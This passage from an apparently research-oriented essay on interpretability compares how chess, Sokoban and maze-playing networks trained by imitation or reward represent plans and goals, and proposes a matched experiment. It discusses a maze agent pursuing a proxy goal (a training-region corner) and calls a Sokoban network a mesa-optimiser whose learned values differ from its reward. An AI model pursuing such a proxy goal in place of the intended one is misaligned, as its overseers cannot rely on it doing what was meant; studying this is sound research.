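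In another of the six puzzles, a queen check leads only to a draw, but the value head scored it at 71%. The preferred method raised the probability of this check from 34% to 60%. The policy moved towards a wrong move that the value head had overrated, which is roughly the result that the test of error is meant to detect. However, training might only have taught the policy to favour moves that the value head had scored highly, in which case the network need not use any estimate of who is winning when it chooses a move.

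The value head's estimates hardly improved. In the corrected positions, its median estimate (the chance of winning minus the chance of losing) rose from 0.02 to 0.08, while the probability the network gave the right move rose by an average of 36 percentage points. If the right move were worth 0.5 more than the alternatives on the value head's scale, the estimate should have risen by about 0.18. This comparison is crude, because it compares a median with an average and the true difference in value is unknown. Still, retraining seems to have changed the network's moves more than its estimates of who is winning.

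I therefore think re-ranking is the better description of this experiment. The experiment doesn't show what reward does to a pure imitator, because Leela's value head had learned from game results from the start. Miłosz and colleagues also compared only outputs. They conjecture that reward undoes some of the suppression of winning moves that Sandmann and colleagues found in the late layers of another Leela network. Repeating the layer-by-layer readings before and after retraining would test this directly.

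### Plans in a network trained by reward

Networks trained only on reward, without imitation, show what a successful search for a plan looks like. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that runs through its three layers three times before each step. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square and carries them over to the next step. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes used only the 32 numbers at that square, and did far better than probes given the board itself.

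They then built levels with a short route and a long one. To steer the network onto the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel to the square where the long route begins. Each figure is a range across the three layers.

| Edit | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
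| Send the player the long way | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Push a box the long way | 56–81% | 4–32% |

An edit counted as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The look-ahead experiments on Leela include no such result.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar network and also looked for something closer to a goal, the target the next box would go to. When the researchers edited the direction in which a box would move, the network followed the edit 43.7% of the time. This rose to 77.8% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. For edits to the next box's target, the figures were 4.6% and 13.2%. The probe for the next target was also much less accurate than the one for direction, so either the network doesn't store its next target in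 a simple form or the probe missed it.

Some edits failed or didn't last. The researchers couldn't make the network push a box against a wall where it would obviously get stuck. When they laid out a roundabout route and then stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better one. So something other than the edited plan still favoured routes that solve the level.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the plan forms. They studied the network's channels, each of which holds one number per square. In many channels, a high number on a square means a box there will move in a particular direction, such as right. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete on the same square,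 the stronger suppresses the weaker.

The researchers identified 59 channels that hold paths and 37 others. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the others. Doing the same to only 37 of the path channels, chosen at random, still lowered the rate by 41.3%.

The paper concludes that this network is a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned optimiser. It also argues that the path channels act as a value function that differs slightly from the reward. The reward deducts 0.1 for every step, but the strength of a path doesn't depend on its length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because shorter paths connect first, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer of two routes. So the network explicitly represents the connection to a target, but not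 its preference for short routes. Its representation of the connection is a better candidate for a goal representation than anything yet found in a chess imitator.

It's less clear that reward was necessary. A network that copied an expert Sokoban player would also have to predict where each box was going, and path channels would help it do that.

One of the network's habits probably does depend on reward. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step lowers its reward by 0.1. When Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) held the player still for the first six steps, about 75% of the early circles disappeared, so the network seems to use the extra steps as computing time. A network trained to copy a solver that never wastes a step would have no chance to learn this habit, because every circle would count as a string of wrong predictions.

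### Finding the cheese is easier than finding "winning"

The maze network that Mini and colleagues steered by editing its record of the cheese's location also learned from reward, receiving 10 points for reaching the cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the top right instead. Among about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top right diverged, it reached the cheese in 71.4%. Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese.

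Steering also affected the network's pursuit of the two destinations separately. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations with and without cheese in a maze and used the difference as a steering direction. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding a second direction, made by extending the maze upwards at the top right, made the network more likely to go to that corner. Applying both changes at once produced both effects. But adding the cheese direction didn't increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner direction didn't reduce corner-seeking, so neither direction simply controls how strongly the network pursues a destination.

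A network trained to win can learn a different goal that happened to coincide with winning during training. So finding that a chess network trained this way represents a goal wouldn't show that the goal is checkmate.

The search is unusually easy in both the maze and Sokoban because the target is a visible object on a particular square and the network's activations are laid out in the same grid as the board. Researchers can move the target, see which activations move with it, and then edit those. Even so, they found only part of the maze network's mechanism. Edits to one channel scored an average of 0.647, and edits to all 11 known cheese channels scored 0.695, on a scale where 1 means the network is certain to take every step of the direct path. Moving the real cheese worked better than either.

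Winning at chess does not correspond to a particular square on the board. The closest equivalent to the cheese is the opposing king, but making a network represent the king on c8 instead of g8 would only change where the network attacks. There are also no pairs of training positions that differ only in what counts as winning.

### A matched comparison

A brief search found no study that trains the same network design on the same game by imitation and by reward and then compares the internals. AlphaGo's two policy networks come close, since they shared a design and starting weights, but Silver and colleagues compared how they played, not their internals. Tomlin and colleagues did probe the internals of two Go networks, one trained on human games and the other on its own games, and the probes gave nearly identical scores.

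Differences in data are the main difficulty. A rewarded network plays its own games, so it sees different positions from the imitator and usually ends up stronger. Any difference inside it could come from either of these instead of from the reward. A third network would help to separate them:

1. Train an imitator on an expert's moves, with no value head.
2. Copy its weights into a second network and train that on the results of its own games, as AlphaGo's developers did, again with no value head.
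3. Copy the first imitator's weights again, and train this network to predict the rewarded network's moves in the rewarded network's own games, without the results.

The third network, which has only ever copied, should end up playing almost exactly like the second. Researchers could then test all three networks in the same way, by probing for who is winning in positions with equal material, editing that estimate, and patching the square of the follow-up move. The probes would need the usual controls, and the edits would need to allow for differences in confidence, because a network that puts 99% probability on one move is harder to shift than one that puts 60% on it.

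| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All three networks estimate who is winning, and the estimate affects their moves equally | Copying the original expert was enough |
| All three have the estimate, but it affects the rewarded network's moves most | Reward teaches a network to use what copying supplied |
| Only the rewarded network has it | Reward creates something that copying the same moves doesn't |
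| The rewarded network and its imitator have it, but the first imitator doesn't | Better moves or different positions matter, and the reward itself doesn't |
| None of them has it | They play well by other means, or the probe misses it |

The third result would be the clearest evidence that a network can copy an expert well without representing the expert's goal, because two networks that behave nearly the same way would differ in whether they represent who is winning. Researchers would have to repeat the training several times to rule out chance differences.

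Starting with Sokoban would take little compute, because Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 network has only 1.29 million parameters. They have also released the network and their training code. Someone could train a new network of the same design to copy its moves and then look for path channels. If the copy had them and editing them redirected the boxes, reward wouldn't be needed to explain the plans. The copy would probably walk in circles too, and holding it still at the start of a level would show whether it plans while circling or just repeats the expert's moves.
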